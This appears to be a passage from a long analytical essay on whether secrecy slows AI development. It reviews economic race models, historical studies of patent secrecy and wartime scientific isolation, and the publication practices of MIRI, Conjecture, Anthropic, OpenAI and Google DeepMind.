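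They also consider races in which the loser's system can cause harm, which is closer to the fear of acceleration. Safety then becomes a public good, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose neither state knows either state's capability, enmity is 0.9 and both systems matter equally. Each state then chooses only 55 per cent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's system mattered. The exception is when complete safety was already more than worthwhile. Risk rises in the same way in the other two conditions.

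Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War history. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, and the US Air Force believed that America was far behind. America built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and found that the Soviet Union had four. Better knowledge might have slowed that race. By contrast, the public launch of the first Soviet satellite in 1957 showed the Americans that they were close behind and led them to hurry their own programme.

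These cases fit the model but are weak tests of it. The Soviet claims were lies, so the missile case concerns deception as much as secrecy, and building more missiles differs from skimping on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the satellite race was also less dangerous than the races the model is meant for.

They conclude that states should be open about their position early in a technology's development and more secretive near the end. This advice depends on an assumption they share with Armstrong and colleagues, that rivals who learn each other's position can't agree to do anything about it.

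### When firms can respond to each other

The economic model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* drops that assumption. Two firms decide at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research and institutional preparation advance at a fixed speed, g, slower than full-speed development.

There is no risk as long as neither firm's capability exceeds the level that safety work has reached. Once either firm exceeds it, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Before a disaster, a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall, though less strongly, as its rival's capability rises.

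The firms care only about profit, but they may still choose pacing, which here means advancing no faster than safety does. The following example shows when, using values that are not from the paper. Suppose a year of full-speed research raises a firm's own profit by 82 per cent and lowers its rival's by a third. In the paper's notation, these growth effects are α = 0.6 and β = 0.4. Safety advances half as fast as full-speed research (g = 0.5), and the firms discount future profit at a rate of 0.3 a year.

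If both firms race, profit grows at a rate of α − β, or 0.2 a year. If both pace, it grows half as fast, at 0.1, but without risk. Racing is therefore worth an extra 0.1 a year in growth, and pacing is better for both firms if the risk of disaster costs them at least that much. In general, the yearly rate of disaster must be at least (1 − g)(α − β). In the example this is about a 10 per cent chance of disaster in each year of racing. (If the risk grows as the firms get further ahead of safety, the paper uses the constant rate that would make racing equally attractive.)

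This is also the condition for sustained pacing. Each firm paces as long as both have done so, and both race forever if either speeds up. If each can see the other's progress immediately, a firm that speeds up gains no lead, because its rival speeds up at the same moment. It only exchanges joint pacing for a joint race, which is worth less to it. If the condition fails, each firm prefers the race and no threat can deter them.

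A risk high enough to sustain pacing may still be too low to rule out racing. In the example, when the yearly rate of disaster is between 0.1 and 0.3, a firm will pace if it expects its rival to pace, and will usually race if it expects its rival to race. Above the upper limit, which is (1 − g)α, a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never slowed down.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* works through a case between the two limits, in which the leader slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if the leader had raced from the beginning. The loss is small, but it makes slowing down alone a bad choice for a firm that cares only about profit.

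Faster safety work lowers both limits because pacing then sacrifices less growth. If safety work in the example advanced three quarters as fast as full-speed research, pacing would need a yearly disaster rate of only 0.05.

Starting late makes pacing harder. If both firms are already beyond the safe level, pausing doesn't remove the risk at once, because the systems they have built remain dangerous until safety catches up. With a yearly disaster rate of 0.2, the two firms in the example would accept a joint pause of up to about 19 months, but would rather race if safety needed longer than that.

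### Why hidden progress makes cheating more attractive

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes a fixed lag between development and deployment to represent AI models that a company keeps internal for a while. A rival learns of the company's progress only at deployment.

Suppose the lag is six months and both firms in the example have agreed to pace. One of them secretly goes from half speed to full speed. By the time its rival notices, the cheater has gained a lead equal to three months of full-speed research, and a longer lag would make that lead larger. The rival then races at the same speed, so it never closes the gap, and the cheater keeps higher profits until a disaster ends them.

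Applying the paper's formula to the example gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive.

| Chance of disaster in one year of racing | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 5% | None, because both firms prefer to race |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 14% | 15 months |
| 18% | 35 months |
| 26% or more | Any lag |

The exact lags mean little because they come from invented profits and discount rates, but the pattern is more useful. Openness about internal progress helps only if the risk is in the middle of the range, where shortening the lag can determine whether an agreement survives. If the risk is low, the firms race even with perfect knowledge of each other, and if it is high enough, they can sustain pacing even with long lags.

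The paper suggests one way to shorten it is an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation, such as the AI testing group METR, that tracks a developer's progress from inside the company. An evaluator could tell rivals how capable a firm's latest model is without revealing how the firm built it. Pacing of this kind requires firms to share how far along they are, but they can still keep their methods secret.

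This conclusion differs from the warning in *Racing to the Precipice* because the two models allow rivals different responses to what they learn. In the older model, a team that discovers a close rival can respond only by giving up safety. In the newer model, a firm that sees its rival keeping to the agreed pace has a reason to do the same. Publishing one's position is therefore much safer if rivals have already agreed how they will respond. Without an agreement, the older warning still applies, particularly if the leading laboratories are nearly level.

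The result depends on the threat of a renewed race, so rivals must be able to see cheating and react to it. Both are easier in the model than in practice, because capability in the model is a single number that both firms understand in the same way. Real developers could argue for months about whether a new AI system breaks an agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, studies firms that can't restart once they have stopped. If the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If neither can reliably see whether the other has stopped, they enter a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to give way.

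The model with a lag also assumes that a system creates risk only after deployment. The attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample. Its main driver, Commey notes, was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. If hidden models are dangerous too, a cheating firm exposes itself to disaster sooner, so it has somewhat less reason to cheat. Everyone else would face that risk without knowing about it.

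*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that revealing a firm's position teaches its rival nothing about methods, and that promising published results never draw a third company into the race. In its model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms spend on it, and the firms ignore the harm a disaster would do to the public. The paper notes that pacing would be easier to sustain if they took some of that harm into account. In the example, an executive who privately thinks the yearly risk is 2 per cent would still have no commercial reason to pace, however well an evaluator could observe the other firm.

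## Statistical studies of secrecy and rivals' progress

In the models, the delay before a rival catches up is mostly an invented number. Economists have measured how fast real knowledge spreads, mainly with patents and scientific papers, because these carry dates and cite the work they build on. Anyone who wants to slow AI through secrecy has to assume that a secret slows other developers, including friendly and domestic ones, and that rivals won't soon learn it anyway. The evidence for the first assumption is fairly good, but the evidence for the second is much weaker, especially in AI.

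### Secret patents in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the American patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in 25, covering radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and much else. The government lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, uses this sudden end to estimate how secrecy affected later invention.

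Gross could not compare secret patents directly with open ones, because officials had chosen the more important inventions to keep secret. Once published, the secret patents drew more than one and a half times as many citations as a typical patent of the same class and year. He therefore compared long secrecy with short secrecy. A secrecy order delayed a patent from 1940 by about two and a half years but hardly delayed one from 1945, because the war was nearly over. He compared each secret patent with others of its class and year, then tested whether the early secret patents did worse, relative to those others, than the late ones.

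Among patents belonging to firms or inventors without a government research contract, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely than those from 1940 ever to be cited. Patents that officials had examined but left open showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy itself made the difference. Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years later, and the gap then faded. Gross concludes that the country lost a generation of follow-on inventions but kept its knowledge of the originals.

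The study finds no detectable effect of secrecy for contractors of the wartime research agency that Vannevar Bush ran. Secrecy probably isolated these contractors less because they could ask permission to share a secret invention with people they vouched for, especially military suppliers.

Secrecy also drove some inventors out of their fields. The table covers patent holders active in a field before the war that received at least one secrecy order there. It shows how much their chance of patenting in that field changed with each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of their wartime applications placed under secrecy.

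| Patent holders | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −2.7 points | −3.0 points | −2.5 points |
| Without a government research contract | −4.0 points | −3.8 points | −2.6 points |
| Government research contractors | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −6.7 points | −6.5 points | −4.0 points |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

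Firms that stopped patenting may have kept inventing in secret. Gross doubts that this explains much, because large firms would then have reacted more than small ones, and they reacted less. A bigger problem in applying his results to AI is that a secrecy order also withholds the patent and can keep a product off the market. He searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared there, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. An AI company that keeps a training method secret can still sell the model, so it has much less reason to leave the field.

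It is also unclear how much the orders slowed whole fields. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew faster than others both before and after the war. Gross thinks the effect on total invention may have been limited, though he has no clean comparison group to test this.

### Secrecy orders since 1951

Wartime may be a special case. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) studies secrecy orders under the peacetime Invention Secrecy Act. The patents it covers date from 1982 to 2000, and the government later released all of them.

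Nobody can cite a patent they have never seen, so de Rassenfosse and colleagues count citations to the earlier patents that secret inventions built on. Suppose two antenna patents from 1980 each have three citations by 1988. That year, one inventor improves on the first antenna and receives a secrecy order, while another improves on the second and publishes as usual. If secrecy holds back research, the first patent should receive fewer citations than the second from then on, because people who would have built on the hidden improvement never see it.

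The main comparison is between 505 older patents that led to a secret invention and 1,244 that led to an open one. The two groups are matched on technical class, year, whether the owner was American or foreign, and the number of citations up to the date of the secrecy order. All the orders lasted more than three years. While they were in force, the patents that led to secret inventions received about 1.35 fewer citations each, or 41 per cent of the average for the whole sample. Five years after the secret patents came out, the shortfall was 45 per cent. A statistical method better suited to counts gives 29 and 33 per cent. The result also holds when the measure is the number of patents with similar wording instead of citations, so it doesn't depend on citation habits alone.

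As a check, they repeated the test with orders that lasted less than a year and found no effect. Orders that short shouldn't matter, because the office didn't publish applications before granting them, which would have taken at least that long anyway.

Defence contractors' citations fell by about 27 per cent of the sample average, and everyone else's fell by about 72 per cent. If companies in sensitive fields had only stopped applying for patents, defence contractors should account for most of the fall, because they knew most about secrecy orders. Like the wartime results, this suggests that secrecy slows outsiders most.

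The fall in citations was clear among inventors more than 500 kilometres away, but not among those closer. Nearby inventors probably learned from each other in ways that a secrecy order on a document couldn't stop. Several frontier developers have their headquarters in San Francisco, so keeping a method secret might slow a distant laboratory more than a nearby one. However, the local figures are imprecise, and unlike most AI researchers, people under a secrecy order risk prison if they talk.

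The study leaves out foreign citations, so it provides evidence about American follow-on work but not about laboratories abroad. De Rassenfosse and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to secrets that companies keep by choice.

### Scientists cut off by the First World War

The First World War divided scientists into an Allied camp, including Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists kept Central scientists out of most international meetings, a boycott that formally ended only in 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures how this separation affected research.

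Librarians at Harvard stamped each journal issue on arrival, so the stamps show how long it took to cross the Atlantic. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days before the war, about 500 in 1917, and still about 100 in the early 1920s. Delivery of the British journal *Nature* slowed from 10 days to 27.

In scientists' papers, the share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent relative to research from home. Citations to foreign research from the same camp fell less. Scientists probably hadn't seen the newer enemy work, rather than refusing to cite it out of patriotism, because they went on citing enemy research from before the war at much the same rate.

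To estimate the harm, Iaria and colleagues compare scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from the enemy camp, such as American biochemists, with scientists whose fields had relied on research from home, such as American biologists. The results imply that the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on foreign research from their own camp also published less, but the fall was too small to distinguish from chance.

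The decline from losing access was at least twice as large for scientists who relied on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who relied on the top 3 or 5 per cent. In absolute terms, scientists who were more productive than average lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the rest.

War disrupts science in many ways, but the results hold when Iaria and colleagues leave out chemists, who did the most weapons work, and when they allow for war deaths. The results compare one group with another, so they don't show how much science as a whole slowed down. The war also cut off conferences, letters and thousands of papers at once, so a laboratory that hides one method while publishing the rest would have a much smaller effect.

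### When a slower field is the aim

All three studies treat lost research as a harm, but someone who fears acceleration can see the same results as signs of success. If secrecy reduces follow-on inventions by 30 or 40 per cent, fewer people are improving a dangerous method. If a firm leaves the field for ten years, its engineers work on something else. Even the lost generation is good news on this view, because the delay continues after the secret is out.

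The studies are also the best available evidence that secrecy can hinder people other than enemies. Most of the inventors in the American data were loyal citizens who would have built on each other's work, and secrecy slowed them.

But secrecy didn't slow everyone. The wartime contractors, which had a government customer and permission to share, carried on. Gross also finds that long secrecy reduced citations from other inventors but not the owners' citations of their own earlier patents. He uses this to check that he is measuring a loss of information, since an owner can't lose access to its own invention. The result is discouraging for AI restraint because it suggests that the holder of a secret keeps building on it. The leading AI developers have capital, customers and their own discoveries, so they probably resemble the contractors more than the small firms that gave up. Secrecy might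 therefore reduce the number of followers without slowing the leaders.

Secrecy could also hold back safety researchers at universities, who may depend on leading results from companies as the biochemists depended on German journals. None of the studies separates research that makes a technology more powerful from research that makes it safer, so we can only guess which of the two secrecy would slow more in AI.

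### How soon rivals find out

The wartime orders seem to have kept inventions out of print. Gross took 1,143 new word stems from the titles of wartime patents and tracked them in the text of later patents and a large collection of scanned books. Before 1945, words from secret patents spread no faster than words from open ones. Use of the words from secret patents jumped in 1945, when the secrecy ended. This is good evidence about what the public could read, but it would not reveal what spies reported to Moscow.

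Companies that rely on ordinary trade secrecy appear to do much worse. In a 1985 study using data from 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, on average. They generally learned in detail how the product or process worked within about a year.

In terms of AI restraint, knowing about a firm's development decision is mostly knowledge of position, and knowing how a process works is knowledge of methods. Mansfield's figures don't support the expectation that methods, being harder to describe, stay secret longer. The comparison is rough, since a firm makes its decision long before it has a product to reveal.

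A rival may know how something works without yet using it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures how long one organisation's work takes to appear in another's citations. Between firms, the most common delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. If Mansfield's figures still held in the period studied, rivals knew most secrets long before they built anything on them. Because these delays concern work that anyone could read, a rival would need some time to catch up even if the leader published everything.

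An AI developer can't use either source to predict how long its own secrets will last. Mansfield's firms made industrial products, and an average across 100 firms could include some secrets that lasted for a decade. AI researchers also work faster than people in most industries, which might shorten both delays.

### Measured lags in AI

AI progress is easy to compare across developers because they test their models on the same tasks. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) report in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that cheaper open-weight models have matched the abilities of expensive closed ones after a short delay, often less than a year. That fits the gap of four to seven months that Commey cites.

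These figures sort models by whether the public can download them, so they don't give separate lags for domestic, allied and Chinese laboratories. Some of the best open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, come from China, so a short lag does suggest that Chinese developers are not far behind. But the figures never count an American rival or an allied laboratory as a follower if it keeps its weights private, even if it has just learned the leader's method. Someone who worries about every developer would most want to know about those cases.

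The lag between releases also omits any time the first company used its model internally before release. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a rival that matches it four to seven months after release is seven to ten months behind.

Fogelson and colleagues point out another difficulty, which is that the gap can shrink or grow depending on what one measures. They compare a frontier developer that spends more on computing every year with one whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from the same improvements in algorithms and chips. On any test with a maximum score, the two must eventually converge, because neither can exceed 100 per cent. On a measure without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap may persist or widen. (Under some technical conditions, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm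 of computing power.)

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading a single measure can be. Suppose that each year, better algorithms and cheaper chips together quadruple the effective computing a fixed budget buys. This is close to the figures in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), where algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year and chips deliver about 1.3 times as much per dollar. A rival keeps its budget fixed, while the frontier developer doubles its spending every year, so the developer's effective computing grows eightfold annually. Both start with a score of 80 per cent on a test, and errors halve whenever effective computing rises 64-fold.

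| Years since the start | Frontier score | Fixed-budget score | Gap in score | Time since the frontier had the follower's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 2.9 points | 1 year |
| 6 | 97.5% | 95.0% | 2.5 points | 2 years |
| 12 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 0.9 points | 4 years |

The follower is catching up in points but falling further behind in time, so someone could cite the score to argue that secrets leak or the years to argue that they hold.

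Both would be wrong, because the two developers in this example know the same methods from the beginning, and the whole lag comes from the money one of them spends on chips. A real lag may come from both secrecy and spending, and its length alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributes.

### Whether rivals copied, bought or rediscovered the method

Suppose a company releases a model in January and a rival matches it in July. The rival may have hired an engineer who knew the method, trained its own model on the first model's answers, found the method by itself, or made up for a worse method by buying more chips. A chart of test scores would show the same six-month lag in each case.

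Whether secrecy could have gained the leader time depends on how the rival caught up. If the rival learned the method from an engineer, stricter secrecy might have gained the leader more time. If it copied the answers of the leader's model, hiding the method would have done nothing, though limiting access to the model could have helped. If the rival found the method itself, the leader could have prevented every leak and still gained no time.

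Barnett's study gives some idea of how easy rediscovery might be. It catalogues 36 pretraining innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computing power their inventors used. About half needed no more than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that frontier developers buy by the thousand. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, ran their experiments on machines with eight much older chips, which had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation in total, although several required many chips at once for a short test.

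The need for computing power would therefore not have stopped most serious rivals from finding these methods themselves. But the amount of hardware used to develop new innovations has roughly doubled each year. If this continues, a typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028, which would exclude most universities but not other frontier developers.

The figures probably understate the difficulty, because Barnett counts the experiments that inventors reported, and inventors seldom report failed ones. A rival that doesn't know what works may have to try many bad ideas first.

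Of the 17 innovations the catalogue lists for DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had developed 5, and the other 12 came from elsewhere. Barnett warns that even 5 may be too high a share, because developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek could copy the 12 without spying because their inventors had published them. But a policy of secrecy would try to protect methods that the catalogue is likely to miss. A developer is unlikely to cite a method it stole or learned from a new employee, and the catalogue leaves out discoveries that closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept to themselves.

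To test whether secrecy delays rivals in AI, researchers would need something like the sudden change of November 1945. They could take methods that several laboratories stopped publishing on a known date and compare how soon rivals adopted them with how soon rivals adopted similar methods that stayed public. They would also need to know which methods rivals use internally, because a company that has adopted a secret method has good reason not to announce it.

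## How AI organisations have withheld research

AI organisations seldom reveal what research they withhold, but several have explained why they withhold it. Readers can compare these organisations by what they withheld, whom they withheld it from, and whether they kept using it themselves. The last point matters most to someone who fears acceleration, because keeping a secret doesn't slow the organisation that holds it.

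### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, studies how people could keep control of AI that is smarter than they are. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, then its director, announced that the institute would keep most new results internal. It would release a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because it expected a particular benefit to safety.

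The research was mostly basic theory. Soares called it "deconfusion", meaning learning to think clearly about questions people can so far discuss only in muddled terms, such as what it means to aim an AI system at a goal. He expected a good theory to make safe AI possible, but feared it might also help people build unsafe AI.

He used two examples from mathematics to explain the problem. Interval arithmetic calculates a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, which shows how large an error could be. It doesn't make computers any faster, so MIRI could safely publish an insight like it. Probability theory was central to the discovery of systems that can recognise a cat in a photograph, though it can't do this itself. Publishing an insight like that might speed up AI many years later. Since MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of insight it had, it preferred to wait, possibly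 for a very long time.

MIRI also hoped that secrecy would speed up its own work. Its researchers had noticed that they avoided some ideas because they hadn't yet considered whether the ideas were dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group.

MIRI's policy withheld its findings from everyone outside the institute, including other safety researchers, although MIRI could choose to share a finding with a group it trusted. Its own staff kept using the findings. This was much less worrying than a frontier developer doing the same, because MIRI used its findings for further theory and didn't train frontier models.

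In December 2020 MIRI announced that its secret research had largely failed and would no longer be its main focus. In January 2024 it put policy work and public communication ahead of research, and it now wants governments to halt frontier AI development. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since open research on such hard problems might have failed too. Outsiders can't judge whether MIRI withheld anything dangerous, because most of the work remains unpublished.

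### Whom MIRI's secrecy slowed

One critic, who had spent much of a career around people trying to keep secrets, argued in an online discussion that MIRI's secrecy would slow its allies more than anyone else. On this view, once more than two or three people know a secret, secrecy mainly affects how fast it spreads. Safety researchers work in small, scattered groups and would hear of MIRI's ideas late, through rumour. MIRI couldn't solve this by telling only the people who needed its ideas, because it wouldn't always know who they were.

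A large company or government that obtained an idea could share it with its whole staff within days. It would also be better at hiding whatever it built on the idea. The critic thought safety researchers' main advantage was being quick to take up new ideas and change course, and that secrecy would take that advantage away.

*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* makes the related complaint that, in some areas, hardly anyone outside MIRI knows what the institute tried, what failed or why. Other researchers may therefore spend years on an approach that MIRI has already abandoned.

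MIRI had conceded part of this in advance. Soares expected to lose feedback, collaborators, recruits and donations, and he called the harm to outside researchers working on the same problems "a real cost". But he wasn't very worried about slowing other people's research, because he thought they were getting little from MIRI's work. Few machine learning researchers used its theories, and many who read its papers misunderstood their purpose. He compared the work to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity and magnetism, which most scientists didn't need because they could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to turn Faraday's discoveries into a few equations.

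Another participant in the online discussion defended secrecy more generally, arguing that it could slow the field considerably. A determined government can probably steal an idea, but many talented researchers don't work for governments and would have to do without it.

Soares's reply is fairly convincing for half-formed ideas, which take a long time to explain and may help nobody, but it is weaker for failed approaches. A short account of which approaches MIRI had given up, and why, would have saved its allies time, and AI developers would usually have learned less from it than from an account of a success. The wartime patents also give the critic some support, because secrecy slowed small outsiders most.

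### Conjecture's three tiers

Conjecture, a London company founded in March 2022 to work on AI safety, wrote more detailed rules. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had also co-founded EleutherAI, an open community of AI researchers that found it hard to hold back dangerous ideas because it worked in public.

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) was intended to stop the spread of information that could bring more capable AI sooner. It classed projects as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while named groups, such as Conjecture and one other laboratory, could know about a private one. Leahy, the coordinator, had access to everything.

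Much of Conjecture's policy resembled classification, including the need-to-know rule, but its test for secrecy was looser. Conjecture made a new technical project secret if it could conceivably lead to more capable AI. A private project could become public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company consented.

The policy also excluded more people than classification does. Conjecture wanted to keep secrets from everyone without a need to know, including people who would never use them, because anyone told a secret might repeat it. In its example, if each of 30 employees has a 95 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do so is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. The same formula gives 77 per cent for a team of five. It assumes that employees act independently, which is a simplification, but it is still a good reason to tell few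 people.

Some of Conjecture's examples of dangerous information contained no new method. For instance, it didn't want outsiders to learn that it had used, or was even interested in, a published technique for training models faster, because that might draw attention to something others had overlooked.

Conjecture's rules limited what employees could say but left the company free to use its secrets. The company had separately committed not to build models for its products that went beyond the state of the art. Such limits on use are rare among these cases, and this one would loosen whenever another company advanced the state of the art.

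Conjecture's *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (November 2022) reported that many people had praised the policy but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one. Conjecture knew of only one that had adopted one privately. Other developers went on releasing stronger models, and the company concluded that its attempts at coordination had not slowed AI capabilities relative to safety, but it kept its own policy. Leahy, who ran Conjecture until 2026, turned to persuading people outside his own organisation, as MIRI's leaders had. He is now a director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

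### Anthropic's unpublished capabilities work

Anthropic stated a similar aim in March 2023, but it was a frontier developer. The company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally didn't publish research on making AI more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress. It did publish safety research, which it hoped would help the whole field.

Anthropic had also held back a finished model. It trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began offering Claude to customers in 2023, when it judged that the gap between Claude and other public systems had narrowed. This went further than keeping a method secret, because Anthropic gave up the income and publicity that Claude might have brought for about a year. The decision probably delayed the public release of such chatbots by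 only a few months, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Some people took this caution as a sign of a broader strategy. In an online discussion of the statement *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a reader recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front of the field but not at the very front, so that it could do relevant safety research without speeding up the race. The reader doubted that Claude's release fitted this plan.

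The doubts grew in March 2024, when Anthropic launched Claude 3 and announced that it set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks". A commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call* complained that an investor had left a private conversation believing that Anthropic was committed to not meaningfully advancing the frontier with a launch. The story is second-hand, and the 2023 statement contains no such promise. Amodei's more recent view is that Anthropic has more influence when it is ahead, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of staying behind.

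Anthropic appears to have kept most of its training methods unpublished, as its statement promised, and has used them to build a series of stronger models. Rivals could not read about the methods but saw the results in each release. Someone who fears acceleration would probably have preferred a company that published more and built less, unless the methods were very valuable to others.

### GPT-4 and the forecasters

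In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing text, but withheld the largest version in case people used it for deception. It published a description of the method, so other developers with enough computing power and data could build a similar model. OpenAI released the full model nine months later.

In March 2023 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-4 but kept its method secret. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's size, the hardware and computing power used, how OpenAI assembled the data or how it trained the model. OpenAI attributed this to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to share further details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

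Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a more important reason than safety for withholding research, though he expected this to change.

OpenAI also tried to predict whether launching GPT-4 would speed up the field. The *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks, says OpenAI feared a race in which developers lowered their safety standards and powerful AI arrived sooner. OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to consider how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect signs of such a race. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter announcement than GPT-3's.

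OpenAI had spent eight months on safety research and testing, partly because of this concern, but it didn't wait the further six months. It also noted from other recent launches that keeping publicity quiet has limited value when a product gives people easy access to new abilities. It presumably learned this from ChatGPT, which became hugely popular even though OpenAI had launched it with little publicity.

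The forecasts are weak evidence of how much a delay would have achieved, because OpenAI didn't publish an estimate of how large the effect would be. They are more useful as evidence of where OpenAI thought the danger came from, since all the options concerned the launch and none concerned publishing the method. A separate OpenAI analysis found that GPT-4 was most likely to have an international effect by raising demand for competing products in other countries. Keeping the method secret doesn't prevent this, because customers and investors respond to what a model can do.

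Keeping the method secret may still have delayed rivals. In July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4's launch, Meta released the largest version of Llama 3 with a long paper on its methods and claimed that the model was comparable in quality to GPT-4. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of that time was due to OpenAI's secrecy and how much to the work and money Meta would have needed anyway.

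### Publication delays at Google DeepMind

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI and other competitors built their language models on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had become much less willing to share such work. Seven current and former researchers told the newspaper about stricter reviews and more bureaucracy before publication. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months. One researcher couldn't imagine Google publishing the transformer papers now.

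According to three former researchers, Google DeepMind was most reluctant to publish innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made Google's Gemini model look worse than its rivals. The laboratory replied that it remained committed to advancing research and that its teams could still publish under its updated policies. It could reasonably add that all its competitors were reading its papers while publishing less and less themselves.

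Google's six-month delays in publishing research meant that anyone who relies on published papers had to wait, including university researchers and safety researchers at other companies. Google could use the findings in Gemini in the meantime. The reported motives were mainly commercial, but someone who fears that AI progress is speeding up might welcome the delays anyway.

### Why silence does not reveal a motive

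A company's motive for keeping a method secret matters, even though the effect can be the same. A company that fears accelerating AI development should also be willing to limit its own use of the method, while one that wants profit has no such reason and may publish as soon as publishing becomes more profitable.

An outsider sees only that no paper has appeared. Suppose the outsider thinks a company is equally likely to want to keep research from adversaries or from all competitors, and that with either motive it would withhold a cheaper training method nine times out of ten. If no paper appears, the outsider still has no reason to think one motive more likely than the other. A company may also have more than one motive. Even MIRI, which had no product to protect, withheld research partly to save the time that writing papers takes.

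Findings that the two motives would treat differently are more informative.

| Finding | A company that fears acceleration | A company that protects its profits |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper way to train models | Withholds it | Withholds it |
| A capability method that its own products can't use | Withholds it | May publish it for prestige, or sell it |
| A test showing that its own model is less safe than a rival's | Publishes it, if it doesn't help attackers | Withholds it |
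| A safety technique that doesn't improve capability | Publishes it | May keep it as a selling point |

By this test, the reported reluctance at Google DeepMind to publish unflattering comparisons suggests commercial secrecy. Anthropic's decision not to sell the first Claude in 2022 suggests a different motive, though a company might also delay a product because it isn't ready. Such evidence is usually hard to get because outsiders seldom learn about papers that a company has blocked.

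Conjecture published its secrecy policy so that others could hold it to account, and told its staff that, if asked, they should admit to keeping secrets and explain why. Publishing the policy helps a little, because outsiders can complain if the company breaks it. But they still can't check whether a particular secret is dangerous, so a company could call a valuable trade secret an information hazard.

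An independent reviewer would have to see withheld research to check a claim that publishing it would be dangerous. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding disputed claims about information hazards, and four levels of disclosure that also allow for commercial confidentiality. Independent checking appears to be rare even for published safety research. In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. Only one person judged the papers, and with such a small sample the true share citing these checks could be as high as 28 per cent, but companies' unpublished work is unlikely to receive more outside scrutiny.

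### Project Glasswing

In 2026 developers began to limit some finished models to chosen users, mainly because the models were so good at breaking into software. This is much like classification, which limits who can see secrets.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and reported that it had found thousands of serious weaknesses in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Because both attackers and defenders could use the model, Anthropic decided against a general release and set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access for defensive work.

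The partners at launch included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. These payments address one of Commey's concerns, that withholding a model hurts defenders with little money, but only for the defenders on the list.

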